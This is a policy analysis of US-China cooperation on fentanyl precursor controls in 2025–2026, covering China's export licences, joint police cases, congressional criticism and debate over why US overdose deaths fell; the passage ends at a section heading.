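China added chemicals to its licence requirement twice more in 2026, after the tariff was reduced, which suggests that it did not introduce the licences only to get the reduction. Both additions came around meetings between the two presidents. On 22 May, a week after Trump's visit to Beijing, China added three fentanyl precursors. On 22 September, days before Xi met Trump in Washington, it added another two chemicals used to make illegal drugs, bringing the total to 18.

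Scheduling restricts a chemical from the factory onwards, but the export licence is required only when the chemical leaves China for one of the named countries. If a chemical is on the licence list but not scheduled, a trader in Shanghai can buy it, store it and truck it across the country without a drug-control permit. He can also export it to Germany without the special licence, but he needs that licence if he declares Mexico as the destination. Zha Daojiong writes in Fulcrum's *Sino-US Action Against Drugs Keeps Functional Cooperation High* that Chinese officials cannot release a listed chemical until the authorities in the destination country have approved the shipment. Mexican and American regulators can therefore refuse a shipment before it leaves China.

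The licence is weaker than scheduling, but China can introduce it much faster. China took more than seven years to schedule seven fentanyl precursors, while the licence list reached 18 chemicals in ten months. No UN commission has to vote on an addition, and Chinese manufacturers who sell at home or to most of the world don't have to change anything, so they have less reason to object.

The licences also weaken Beijing's old argument that it could not punish sales of unlisted chemicals. Global Times reports that Wei Xiaojun, head of the Ministry of Public Security's narcotics bureau, presented the new list as a way to keep non-scheduled chemicals out of North American drug laboratories. Anyone who now ships one of the 18 to Mexico without a licence breaks Chinese export rules, even if the chemical is not scheduled. A few years ago, some companies advertised these chemicals with a promise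 to clear Mexican customs. A company that did so now would be giving Chinese police evidence against itself.

Rerouting is the obvious weakness. An exporter can sell to a trading company in an unlisted country and truthfully declare that destination, and the trading company can then send the goods on to Mexico. The Chinese customs officer sees an ordinary sale that needs no special licence. Yates told the House subcommittee that precursors already travel through third countries, citing India and Europe. The quantities are so small that the extra freight would hardly deter anyone. A seller can also lie about the contents, as Amarvel offered to do, or switch to a chemical that is not among the 18. Yates says some Chinese suppliers have already moved to "designer" precursors that fall outside the controls.

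Rerouting adds some risk for traffickers because it involves another company, another set of documents and another customs service, any of which can expose the shipment. But a worldwide rule would deal with the problem better, and the White House said China had promised one in Busan for at least some chemicals.

It is also difficult to tell how strictly China applies the licences. Chinese officials have publicised the number of chemicals on the list, 18, but this does not show how strictly the rules are enforced. More useful figures would be how many licences exporters have applied for, how many the ministry has refused and how many people police have charged with shipping without one.

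### New opioids, warnings and sentencing rules

China also extended its scheduling in 2026. At a 17 June press conference, the NNCC named three families of drugs under class-wide control, which were fentanyl-related substances, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes. By early October China had added the orphines, another group of synthetic opioids, according to the Congressional Research Service. These controls apply inside China as well as to exports, and cover drugs that could replace fentanyl if it became harder to make. Until 2019, regulators had failed to control fentanyl variants before they were widely used.

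The warnings to industry covered more chemicals but had less force. In May 2026 the authorities named eight chemicals, including some that fentanyl makers can use, and told companies not to let them reach illegal drug producers. In September they issued a similar warning about medetomidine, a veterinary sedative, and tartaric acid. Tartaric acid is a common food additive, so it would be unreasonable to control it like a fentanyl precursor. A warning still makes it harder for a seller to claim later that he did not know what a customer wanted the chemical for.

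Shortly before the September summit, China's supreme court, its chief prosecutors and the Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines that set thresholds and standards for convicting and sentencing offenders in fentanyl cases. The guidelines also define which fentanyl-related substances the law covers. The thresholds matter because a few grams would be minor in many drug cases but not in fentanyl cases, and judges who have rarely seen a fentanyl case need to know how to weigh it. The government published separate rules on fentanyl crimes around the same time.

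The guidelines may do less about the precursor trade, which worries Washington most. The Congressional Research Service describes them as mainly concerning fentanyl and related drugs, which few Chinese suppliers still export. They would have mattered more if they had set a clear standard for convicting people who sell unlisted precursors to buyers they know are making fentanyl.

### Joint investigations in 2026

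In December 2025 the Ministry of Public Security said that the two countries had "jointly investigated multiple cases", but gave no details. It gave more information the following year.

In February 2026 DEA officials and their Chinese counterparts met in Colorado Springs to exchange drug intelligence. They discussed chemical supply chains, how to prevent diversion, and illicit finance. This was the eleventh meeting of a group the two governments set up in 2002. It came only 15 months after the Shanghai meeting, so the group was at least meeting more regularly than before.

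In April, police made coordinated raids in the Chinese provinces of Liaoning and Guangdong and in Florida and Nevada. Zha, apparently describing the same operation, says the two sides arrested three Americans and two Chinese nationals for smuggling. That month the United States also returned a Chinese drug fugitive to China, for the first time in recent years. This was a notable concession given American reluctance to return fugitives, which Fulcrum traces to a 1988 case in which Chinese police stopped a shipment of heroin hidden inside dead goldfish. China sent one of the suspects to the United States as a witness, and he applied for and received asylum there. American officials have since weighed Chinese requests for fugitives against legal and political differences between the two countries.

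The ministry announced its most detailed case on 10 September. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026), in early May the FBI had passed on information about two Chinese nationals. Chinese police linked the leads to a case they were already working on and combined the two. In mid-August they arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere and seized a batch of non-scheduled precursors. American authorities had already arrested two US citizens who had allegedly bought such chemicals, made drugs from them in the United States and supplied inmates in several federal and state prisons.

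The drugs in the Hebei case were synthetic cannabinoids, not fentanyl, so the 21 arrests don't show progress against fentanyl suppliers. The case is still relevant to fentanyl because police arrested the suspects even though the chemicals seized were on no control list. Xinhua does not say what the charges were. Since China bans synthetic cannabinoids as a class, prosecutors may be treating the sellers as accomplices in making a banned drug. If so, they could use the same reasoning against someone who knowingly supplies a fentanyl laboratory.

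Xinhua also reported that in August a Chinese court convicted two men of trafficking precursors abroad, in a case that began with a DEA tip in 2023. It did not name the chemicals or give the sentences. A conviction is better evidence than an arrest, and the report suggests that at least one American tip from around the time of the suspension led to convictions, though it took about three years.

At the June press conference, Wei said that his officers had worked with the DEA, the FBI and US immigration and customs investigators, and that American intelligence had helped solve cases that mattered to China too. He added that good relations between the two countries' drug authorities had "not come easily". The cases show police in both countries acting on each other's information, which hardly happened between 2020 and 2023. But none of these accounts identifies a company that supplied fentanyl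 precursors to Mexican cartels. The arrests of the Hubei Aoks executives in 2024 remain closer to what Washington wanted.

American prosecutors meanwhile continued to bring cases. In March 2026 they indicted six Chinese nationals and two pharmaceutical companies over chemicals used to dilute fentanyl. The charges included attempting to provide material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, because the alleged customer was the Gulf Cartel, which the United States had designated as one. Chinese officials have objected to such prosecutions before, but this one did not prevent the April raids.

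### Complaints in Congress

Steve Yates, a China specialist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, appeared before the House subcommittee on 4 June 2026. A 24-year-old relative of his had died in October 2023 after taking a counterfeit Xanax tablet that contained fentanyl. Yates argued that China had done "just enough" to avoid harsher American measures. He said it had added a few chemicals to lists, closed a factory or two and prosecuted a handful of people, but had left alone the part of its chemical industry that profits from the trade. He also said China had taken no public action on American complaints about tax rebates and subsidies for precursor exports.

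Yates's main inference is that a state that watches its citizens so closely must be choosing not to stop the traffickers. The Hubei Aoks arrests partly support him, because they show that Chinese police can find suppliers once someone has named them. It is much harder to find unnamed suppliers in a huge industry that sells mostly legal goods, and China's surveillance of political and religious life is not good evidence that its officials could do so easily. His description of China's record was fairer in June than it would be now, because the Hebei arrests and the sentencing guidelines came later. But neither meets his central demand for verifiable action against the companies that supply the cartels.

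He wanted Washington to use stronger tools, such as threatening to cut Chinese banks off from the American financial system. He said the United States had done this in the mid-2000s to get China to press North Korea over its nuclear programme. Such a threat would worry Beijing far more than sanctions on a small chemical seller with no American assets. But Washington could also lose the police contacts it had only recently rebuilt. The Chinese government had treated the 2020 sanction on a single forensic institute as a reason to withhold help for three years, and a major bank matters far more to it.

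On 27 August members of both parties reintroduced the CCP Fentanyl Sanctions Act in the House. The bill would sanction Chinese chemical makers, online sellers and others who profit from the trade, according to News On AIR's *US lawmakers tighten China-linked fentanyl networks by reintroducing bill* (2026). It would also cover Chinese ships and ports that had "knowingly or recklessly" helped transport illicit synthetic drugs. The word "recklessly" means that a port operator could face sanctions for ignoring obvious warning signs, even without proof that he knew what was in the containers. The bill's sponsors cited a 2024 report by the House committee on China, which alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had subsidised the production of precursors.

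After the May summit, the White House cited "progress in ending the flow of fentanyl precursors" into the United States. But China has been on the US list of major drug-producing and transit countries every year since 2023, and in September 2026 Washington again urged Beijing to act more aggressively on unregulated precursors.

### The embassies' quarrel in Mexico

The US and Chinese embassies in Mexico City traded insults for much of the autumn of 2026. The exchange began on 28 October, when the American ambassador, Ronald Johnson, told business leaders that China "would love" a chaotic and insecure Mexico on the southern US border. The Chinese embassy replied two days later that he was trying to sow discord between China and Mexico, according to Excélsior's *Embajada de China en México responde a Estados Unidos por acusaciones* (2026).

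In mid-November, as leaders gathered in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, the American embassy in Mexico posted that fentanyl "does not begin in Mexico" and that its main ingredients come mostly from China. The Chinese embassy responded with its own graphic blaming weak American regulation and the abuse of medicines, as SDP Noticias' *El fentanilo no empieza en México* (2026) reported. The Chinese embassy also pointed to China's working group with Mexico on precursors, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Embajadas de EE. UU. y China en México cruzan mensajes* (2026).

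On 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, the Americans publicised a seizure of more than 300 tonnes of chemicals bound from Shanghai for the Sinaloa Cartel, enough by their estimate to make almost 190 tonnes of methamphetamine. Infobae's *Embajada de EEUU en México acusa que "China es una importante fuente"* (2026) reports that US agents intercepted the two shipments at sea and that the authorities did not name anyone in China as the sender. The Chinese embassy accused the Americans of talking nonsense and ignoring their own drug problem. A few days later, after the American embassy had shared an article about the Amarvel case over a weekend, the Chinese embassy advised the American embassy's staff to have a coffee and get some rest.

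The American evidence was real, but it predated the Busan meeting. The methamphetamine chemicals were seized in September 2025, and Amarvel's executives had been in custody since June 2023, so neither case shows whether China has kept the promises it made in Busan. More recently, John Wojcik of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, said that the traffickers' way of doing business remained fundamentally the same. Infobae's *Embajadas de EEUU y China en México vuelven a cruzar posturas* (2026) took his comment from a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. If he is right, the licences have done more to change what sellers must avoid than to stop them from selling.

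### Drugs at the Shenzhen summit

The presidents did not join the quarrel when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud had "yielded positive results" and could go further "based on respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no new controls on chemicals. The earlier meetings in Busan, Beijing and Washington had each been accompanied by additions to the licence list, so the Shenzhen meeting produced less on drugs than any of them.

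Trump told reporters at the White House the next day that he and Xi had discussed fentanyl and that much less of it was arriving. He said shipments by sea had fallen by 97 per cent, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. Most of the fentanyl that Americans use comes overland from Mexico, so even an accurate figure for sea shipments would be a poor measure of how much of the drug still reaches them.

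## Did Chinese controls reduce American deaths?

After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that much less fentanyl was arriving, and US drug overdose deaths had indeed fallen. They rose from 106,699 in 2021 to 107,941 in 2022, then fell to 105,007 in 2023 and 79,384 in 2024. By June 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had provisionally counted 68,632 deaths for 2025 and predicted that late reports would bring the total to 69,973, according to Liu. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reported the third yearly fall in a row.

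The table separates deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, from all others. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Year | All overdose deaths | With synthetic opioids | Without synthetic opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 105,007 | 72,776 | 32,231 |
| 2024 | 79,384 | 47,735 | 31,649 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 68,632 | 37,393 | 31,239 |

Nearly all of the fall in overdose deaths was in those involving synthetic opioids. So the cause was probably something specific to fentanyl or to the people who use opioids, rather than a general improvement in the lives of drug users.

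The decline continued into 2026, but more slowly. CDC (2026) predicted 67,798 deaths for the twelve months to March, 12.3 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, put the toll for the year to April at 66,937, 40.5 per cent below an annualised peak of 112,418 in August 2023. The death rate had by then roughly returned to its December 2016 level, according to Post (2026) in *Boring Is Beautiful*. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reported for Axios that deaths still rose in 430 counties in the year to March 2026.

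By November 2026 overdose deaths had been falling for at least 39 months, and they were already down by roughly a third when Biden left office, according to WGCU's *As overdose deaths fall, White House makes misleading claims* (2026). The White House announced that month that deaths had fallen about 41.5 per cent from their peak, but wrongly said most of the fall had come in the previous 18 months, under Trump. The fentanyl tariffs of 2025 therefore can't have started the decline, and most of it came before China's export licences for North America.

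### The case for a supply shock

In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Keith Humphreys, Jonathan Caulkins, Harold Pollack, Bryce Pardo and Peter Reuter argued in *Science* that the fentanyl trade had suffered a supply shock, a sudden fall in the amount or purity of a drug reaching the market. Their paper, *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, puts its start in the middle or second half of 2023 and finds that it continued into 2024.

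Researchers had no direct measure of how much fentanyl was reaching users, so they combined several indirect ones. The DEA reported that the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in 2023 to about 11 per cent by the end of 2024. Police laboratories also reported fentanyl in fewer seizures. American officers seized more than 50,000 pounds of it in 2024, the first year since at least 2019 in which the total did not rise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*. Seizures alone are weak evidence because they also fall when officers search less or traffickers hide their loads better.

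Users' own reports came from Reddit, an online discussion site. *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, an earlier conference paper on this evidence, counted the threads in a fentanyl forum that used the word "drought". The word appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about one in 760) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (about one in 28) between July 2023 and October 2024. People who post about fentanyl on Reddit are not typical users, and a word can spread simply because others are using it, but the timing matches the fall in deaths well.

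In Canada, the comparison case, deaths and supply indicators fell at about the same time as in the United States, although the two countries had pursued "very different policies", as Caulkins said in the University of Maryland's *New Study Finds Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Linked to Recent Drop*. If American treatment programmes or border patrols had caused the American decline, it is not obvious why Canadian deaths would have fallen too.

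The researchers were more cautious about China's role in the supply shock than about whether the shock occurred. In a passage quoted in Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, they called the disruption "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". The university's press release went further, naming restrictions on precursors as the most likely cause. The DEA's 2025 threat assessment provides some support for this explanation. It reported signs that Mexican cartels were struggling to obtain key precursors and that some suppliers in China had become wary of selling controlled ones abroad.

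### What China had done by the middle of 2023

It takes time to ship precursors across the Pacific, make them into fentanyl and move the drug north to the United States. If a precursor shortage started the decline in deaths in mid-2023, the chemicals probably became scarce weeks or months earlier. But at that time Beijing had not yet controlled the precursor 4-AP, and it did not resume drug cooperation until November 2023.

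The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that deaths were already falling when Biden met Xi, but argues that months of earlier diplomacy had begun to produce results. There is little public evidence of such results before November 2023, when China resumed reporting suspicious shipments. Beijing may have quietly told some companies to stop selling, but in June 2023 it was publicly demanding that Washington release Amarvel's executives.

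American sanctions and prosecutions are a more likely cause of the first months of the decline in deaths than Chinese controls. The Treasury's sanctions and the Amarvel indictment came between April and June 2023, and by October the sellers at Hubei Aoks were nervous about American customers. Suppliers in China may have sold less because they feared American agents. In that case the supply shock would still have begun in China, but Chinese controls would not have caused it.

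The timing of the Woodside deal fits the later months better. Nabarun Dasgupta, who studies street drugs at the University of North Carolina, told WGCU that deaths fell fastest between early 2024 and spring 2025. By then China had warned its exporters about orders from the United States and Mexico, and some Chinese companies had reportedly stopped trading. The formal controls came too late to explain much of the decline. When China's controls on three more precursors took effect on 1 September 2024, fentanyl death rates had already fallen by nearly half in a year.

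### What the other explanations predict

Researchers have proposed several other explanations, and more than one may be correct. The explanations differ on when deaths should have fallen and what should have happened in Canada.

| Explanation | Expected timing in the US | Expected pattern in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of Chinese precursors | Sudden fall, some months after chemicals became scarce | Similar fall, if producers bought from the same sellers |
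| Naloxone and treatment | Gradual fall, earliest where programmes grew first | Fall that followed Canada's own programmes |
| Fewer people at risk | Gradual fall, earliest where fentanyl arrived first | Fall that followed fentanyl's arrival in each area |
| Changes in how people use drugs | Gradual fall as users adapted | Fall wherever users adapted in the same way |
| Cartel conflict | Sudden fall after the conflict began | Little change, unless the drugs came from Mexico |
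| Recovery from the pandemic | Fall alongside other social problems | Similar fall, if the pandemic did similar damage |

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, became much easier to obtain during these years, and access to addiction treatment also grew. Reuter told EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, that he doubts naloxone could account for a fall of this size. He also sees little evidence that Americans wanted less fentanyl, because lower demand should have reduced prices, and prices did not fall.

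The number of people at risk may have shrunk because so many had died and fewer young people were starting to use opioids. Those who remained may have learned to take smaller amounts or to smoke fentanyl instead of injecting it. Dealers had also begun mixing fentanyl with sedatives such as xylazine. Many users disliked the sedatives and may have used less fentanyl because of them.

The dates when deaths peaked in each state support the gradual explanations. By Dasgupta's count, death rates peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 more in 2021 and in another 20 before the middle of 2023. So death rates had peaked in about 45 states before the supposed shock in 2023, and a shortage that year cannot explain a decline that began in 2021.

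The timing of the pandemic partly fits the rise and fall in overdose deaths. The sharpest increases followed the waves of COVID-19, and homicides have since fallen steeply as well. But a general social recovery should also have reduced overdose deaths that did not involve synthetic opioids, and those barely changed between 2023 and 2025.

### The replies to the Science paper

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed reply, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, that September. They compared the same DEA purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each of the four US census regions. They reasoned that if purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose and fallen when it fell.

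| Region | Deaths while purity rose (July 2022 to September 2023) | Deaths while purity fell (October 2023 to September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Fentanyl purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent during the first period, yet the death rate fell in every region except the West. The death rate then fell by a similar proportion in all four regions as purity dropped to 11.2 per cent.

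Two measures that both fall will look related even if neither affects the other. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore removed the part of each month's change in purity that earlier months could have predicted, applied the same filter to deaths, and tested whether the remaining changes were correlated. While purity was rising, they found almost no relationship in the Northeast and Midwest and a modest but statistically insignificant one in the West. While it was falling, the relationship was significant in the Northeast and Midwest but not in the South or West.

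They also compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation, which could not plausibly cause an overdose. The unadjusted correlation was 0.63, well above the 0.37 that the Science paper reported for purity. This is a good reason not to rely on the purity correlation.

The reply also casts doubt on the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA shifted its testing towards seizures of at least 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy. In 2023, 44 per cent of its powder samples came from the South and only 14 per cent from the West. But these problems weaken the reply as well as the original paper. If the change in testing produced part of the apparent rise in purity, the fact that deaths did not rise with it is weak evidence about whether stronger fentanyl kills more people. The statistical tests also used only 12 to 15 months of data for each period, so they could easily have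 missed a real effect.

Dasgupta and colleagues found a weak but significant relationship between purity and deaths at the national level over the whole period. Each additional percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 more monthly deaths per 100,000 people. If that estimate were right, the fall in purity of about 13.5 points would account for between a third and a half of the decline in deaths in each region during the second period. They do not accept that conclusion, because the model did not fit the full period well. Their results are still consistent with purity having mattered a good deal in 2024.

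Canada is less uniform than the Science paper's comparison suggests. In Toronto, deaths peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, but fentanyl purity stayed high until early 2024. In British Columbia, where services test drugs that users bring in, stronger fentanyl was associated with more deaths on average, but the relationship varied widely between health districts and was absent in some.

*Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality* (Dahlen, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure, the share of drug seizures in each state that contained fentanyl. The researchers, from New York University and the White House drug policy office, found that this share fell from 28.8 to 23.2 per cent while opioid death rates halved. They associated the drop in the share with about 340 fewer deaths a month, only 9.2 per cent of the decline in deaths.

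That figure probably understates the effect of a national shock. The model removes changes common to all states in a given month, so it measures only whether deaths fell more in states where fentanyl's share of seizures fell more. A shortage that hit the whole country at once would largely disappear from the estimate. The measure also doesn't account for purity, so it can't show whether dealers diluted the fentanyl they sold.

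Other replies objected to attributing the decline to supply alone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published one by a writer who called the Science paper excellent. He had earlier argued that naloxone and more cautious drug use explained the decline better than any intensified drug war.

### Fentanyl in users' urine

Urine tests avoid the DEA's sampling problem because they measure what people have taken. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* found falling levels among people entering treatment. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a much wider set of patients. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2026, concentrations fell by 38.1 per cent in the Northeast, 33.6 per cent in the Midwest and 64.8 per cent in the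 South. Concentrations can fall because the fentanyl is weaker or because people take less of it, so the tests can't distinguish a shortage from a change in behaviour. But they make it less likely that the fall in purity is just a result of how the DEA chose its samples.

In the West, concentrations fell by 59.3 per cent up to the third quarter of 2024, then rose by 268.4 per cent over the next two years, to about 50 per cent above their level at the start of 2023. Deaths also rose in several western states from late 2024. Tanz and colleagues link this to a switch from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger.

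This rebound weakens the case that Beijing caused the decline, because it continued after China had controlled every fentanyl precursor on the international list and begun licensing exports to North America. If Chinese measures were still restricting supply in 2026, they were not enough to stop stronger fentanyl from reaching western users.

Deaths probably fell in more than one stage. They began falling in many states before any shortage, for reasons that differed from place to place. Then in 2024 they fell at almost the same rate in every region, which looks more like the effect of a national change in supply than of dozens of local health programmes. Chinese action after Woodside may have contributed to that second stage. Liu similarly concludes that Chinese controls and enforcement may have helped disrupt supply, but that nobody has established how much they reduced deaths.

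### The estimate of 25 per cent

There is better evidence that an earlier Chinese measure, the class-wide control that took effect in May 2019, saved lives. *Stopping the flow* (Noland, Contreras and Rengifo-Keller, 2025), a working paper from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, estimates that the control reduced American fentanyl deaths by roughly a quarter for three to five months. This estimate does not apply to the Woodside deal or to the export licences.

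They first estimated what determined the street prices of fentanyl and two prescription drugs, oxycodone and alprazolam, and then how fentanyl prices were related to overdoses. They concluded that the Chinese measure temporarily raised fentanyl's street price and that fewer people died while the price was high. This result depends on both estimates, and street prices are hard to observe. Direct shipments from China had also been shrinking for months before May 2019, so comparing the periods before and after the announcement may not isolate the measure's effect.

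News reports have been imprecise about what the study covered. Zhao, in the South China Morning Post, described the Chinese measure as an embargo on fentanyl and its precursors, but the 2019 rule left out most precursors. China Daily quoted Marcus Noland as putting the number of lives saved at "about a thousand people", which is hard to reconcile with a quarter of all fentanyl deaths. Fentanyl killed about 29,000 Americans in 2017, or some 2,400 a month. At that rate, a quarter of three months' deaths would be about 1,800.

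Even if the lower number is right, the law brought a large benefit and required very little of Beijing. The benefit was short-lived, because producers in Mexico replaced the Chinese supply. The decline that began in 2023 has lasted more than three years, whereas earlier restrictions on precursors often had only brief effects, according to the University of Maryland. The longer the decline lasts, the less likely it is that a single Chinese decision caused it, unless China has kept up the pressure on suppliers.

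### How to tell whether enforcement works

American and Chinese officials usually describe their cooperation by counting what they have done. China's export licence list grew from 13 chemicals to 16 in May 2026, and by March 2025 the two governments had exchanged information more than a hundred times. Neither number shows whether less precursor reached Mexico. A new listing may cover a chemical that traffickers have already stopped using, and an exchange may be an American tip that China refused to act on. Governments can also easily increase such numbers before a summit.

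The measures Liu prefers, such as refused licences and blocked payments, would show Chinese officials hindering or punishing someone, but each could mislead on its own. Few refused licences might mean that officials approve everything, or that traffickers no longer apply. A rise in seizures might reflect better searches or a growing trade. Prosecutors can raise their totals by charging minor sellers, and the owner of a closed company can register another one. The evidence would be much harder to dismiss if several of these measures moved together and included names and dates that American investigators could check.

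Testing whether Chinese controls work would still require evidence from Mexico, where effective enforcement should leave laboratories paying more for precursors, waiting longer for them or switching to worse substitutes. American agencies would also need reliable data on drugs at home, and the University of Maryland's account of the Science paper includes a warning that federal drug monitoring has become weaker.

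Payments may be the easiest of Liu's measures to check without Chinese help. In 2024 American financial institutions filed 1,246 reports of suspected fentanyl-related activity, covering about $1.4 billion, and 71 listed a subject with an address in China. The Treasury has also traced payments through Mexican banks, and says one of them, CIBanco, processed more than $2.1 million between 2021 and 2024 from companies in Mexico to companies in China that had shipped precursors for illicit use. Investigators who can identify a seller's payments this way can also see whether the payments stop or move to another bank after China says it has acted.

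## Why Beijing's cooperation rose and fell

China's 2019 drug law probably saved American lives for a few months, and its later measures may have saved more. Washington therefore has good reason to ask why Beijing has sometimes helped and sometimes refused. The table compares the four episodes.

| Episode | What Washington offered or threatened | What Beijing did | How outsiders could check | What ended or renewed it |
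|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-wide control, 2018–2019 | Held off a tariff increase | Controlled all fentanyl-type drugs | American seizures of parcels from China | The law stayed, but Beijing did not get the tariff cut it seems to have expected |
| Stalled enforcement, 2019–2022 | Made requests, brought indictments and sanctioned a police laboratory | Took part in few joint cases, then suspended cooperation | Whether China arrested named suspects and listed UN-controlled precursors on time | The Taiwan visit brought the formal suspension, and the Woodside summit ended it |
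| Woodside deal, 2023–2024 | Lifted the laboratory sanction | Joined a working group, controlled overdue precursors and arrested some suppliers | Arrests of people named in American indictments | The tariffs of 2025 strained it, but contacts survived |
| Tariffs and licences, 2025–2026 | Imposed a 20 per cent tariff, then halved it | Required export licences for 13 chemicals, later 18, and joined raids | The published list of chemicals, though little on refused licences | A court ended the tariff, but China added chemicals around two later summits |

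American officials could check the main result without Chinese help only in 2019, when they could do so by counting the parcels arriving from China. Since then, most of the evidence they need has been in Chinese factories, police files and bank records.

### A simple model of Beijing's choice

The following model is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Beijing takes a step against precursors when

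B + W > C + L

B is China's own benefit from having fewer precursors in circulation. W is what China gains from Washington by acting, including any penalty it avoids. C is the cost of enforcement, and L is the bargaining power China loses by acting.

W depends on how differently Washington treats China if it helps and if it doesn't. A tariff that Washington would keep in either case adds nothing to W, however much it hurts Chinese exporters. L exists because once Beijing has dealt with a problem, it can no longer offer to do so in exchange for something else. L is smaller for a threat that both countries feel, because Beijing could hardly threaten to let its own people suffer.

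| Situation | B | W | C | L | Balance (B + W − C − L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both feel the threat, good relations | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | +9 |
| Both feel the threat, bad relations | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Only Americans feel it, good relations | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Only Americans feel it, bad relations | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −5 |
| Only Americans feel it, good relations, China only lists chemicals | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | +2 |

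If both countries feel the threat, China acts even when Washington offers nothing, because it gains 8 from acting and gives up 5. If only Americans feel it, China gains too little to act on its own, so its decision depends on what Washington is offering at the time. It acts while relations are good and stops when they sour. A quarrel over Taiwan can then stop drug investigations even if nobody has changed their mind about drugs.

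The last row shows why a government with little at stake may prefer listing chemicals to enforcing the lists. Publishing a list takes little effort, and Washington can see it the same day but may need years to learn whether local police are inspecting factories. Beijing can also remove a chemical later, or approve every licence application, so it gives up less bargaining power. In this example, Washington gives China less credit for listing than for full enforcement (4 instead of 6), but China still does better by only listing.

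Chinese officials policed the methamphetamine trade more thoroughly where it directly harmed people in China. Laboratories in southern China once made the drug for Chinese users as well as for Australia and the rest of East Asia. According to Brookings, China shut down that production, but precursors continued to flow from China to drug makers in countries such as Myanmar.

China's export licence lists differ in a similar way. According to Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026), exporters need permits to send 41 chemicals to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, but only 18 to North America. Part of the gap may be because drugs made in Asia need different chemicals. But most of the foreign drugs that Chinese police seize come from the Golden Triangle, so China has more to gain from the longer list.

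The model treats Beijing as a single decision-maker, although ministries and provinces often want different things. The model is also easy to fit to any event by guessing afterwards what Washington must have been offering. The dates provide a stricter test of the competing explanations.

### Drug cooperation as a bargaining tool

In her Brookings testimony, Vanda Felbab-Brown attributes the changes in Beijing's cooperation to issue linkage. She says Beijing became less willing to act from 2020 because its 2019 law had not led Trump to lower tariffs or, later, Biden to ease strategic competition. By the end of 2021, she says, China was no longer interested in meaningful cooperation on drugs.

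In her 2022 Brookings article, Felbab-Brown predicted that China was unlikely to do more unless the whole relationship warmed significantly, and that sanctions and indictments were unlikely to change this. Washington imposed sanctions in April and May 2023 and announced indictments in June. But that summer, as Washington assembled its coalition against synthetic drugs, the State Department's Todd Robinson still said that Beijing had not cooperated in "recent months", according to the South China Morning Post. Cooperation resumed in November, when both governments wanted calmer relations. Felbab-Brown later gave American pressure more credit, but the timing fits her original prediction well.

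China's police cooperation with Australia against methamphetamine also dwindled as the wider relationship became tense. So China's linking of drugs to other disputes extends beyond its rivalry with the United States.

In *Partners needed in war against drugs*, Zhang (2026), who directs a drug policy centre at Shanghai University, gives a Chinese version of this history. He blames three interruptions in cooperation on American actions: the sanction on the police laboratory, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the tariffs of 2025. Two of the three had nothing to do with drugs. He concludes that unilateral pressure can't stop the flow of drugs, but in his own chronology China tightened its export controls after the United States imposed a tariff and then agreed to reduce it. He also says the United States "lifted" the fentanyl tariff after the Busan meeting, though it only halved the tariff.

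Zha Daojiong argues in Fulcrum that the two countries can cooperate on drugs "even without progress on high-level political matters". His evidence includes the joint arrests and the return of a Chinese fugitive in April 2026. But these came shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, when both governments had reason to show goodwill. Police cooperation that continued through a serious quarrel would be stronger evidence.

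### Treaty duties

China's controls of June 2025 are harder to explain by issue linkage. While the 20 per cent tariff was in force and Chinese officials were complaining about it, Beijing announced that it would schedule the last two fentanyl precursors on the international list. In the model, listing a chemical without a reward has a balance of −2, so something else must have mattered.

The 1988 Convention is a plausible explanation for China's controls on the last two precursors, because it obliged China to control both. Liu notes that China's March 2025 white paper had already said this work was under way, so officials may have been finishing what they had started. The tariff did not make them stop, and it might have hurried them.

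The treaty is a better explanation of which precursors China scheduled than of when it scheduled them. Under the same duty, China took less than a year in one case and about 29 months in another. The treaty also did not require two of the main steps Washington obtained by bargaining: China's control of all fentanyl-class drugs in 2019 and its licensing of exports to North America.

### A vast industry and its local protectors

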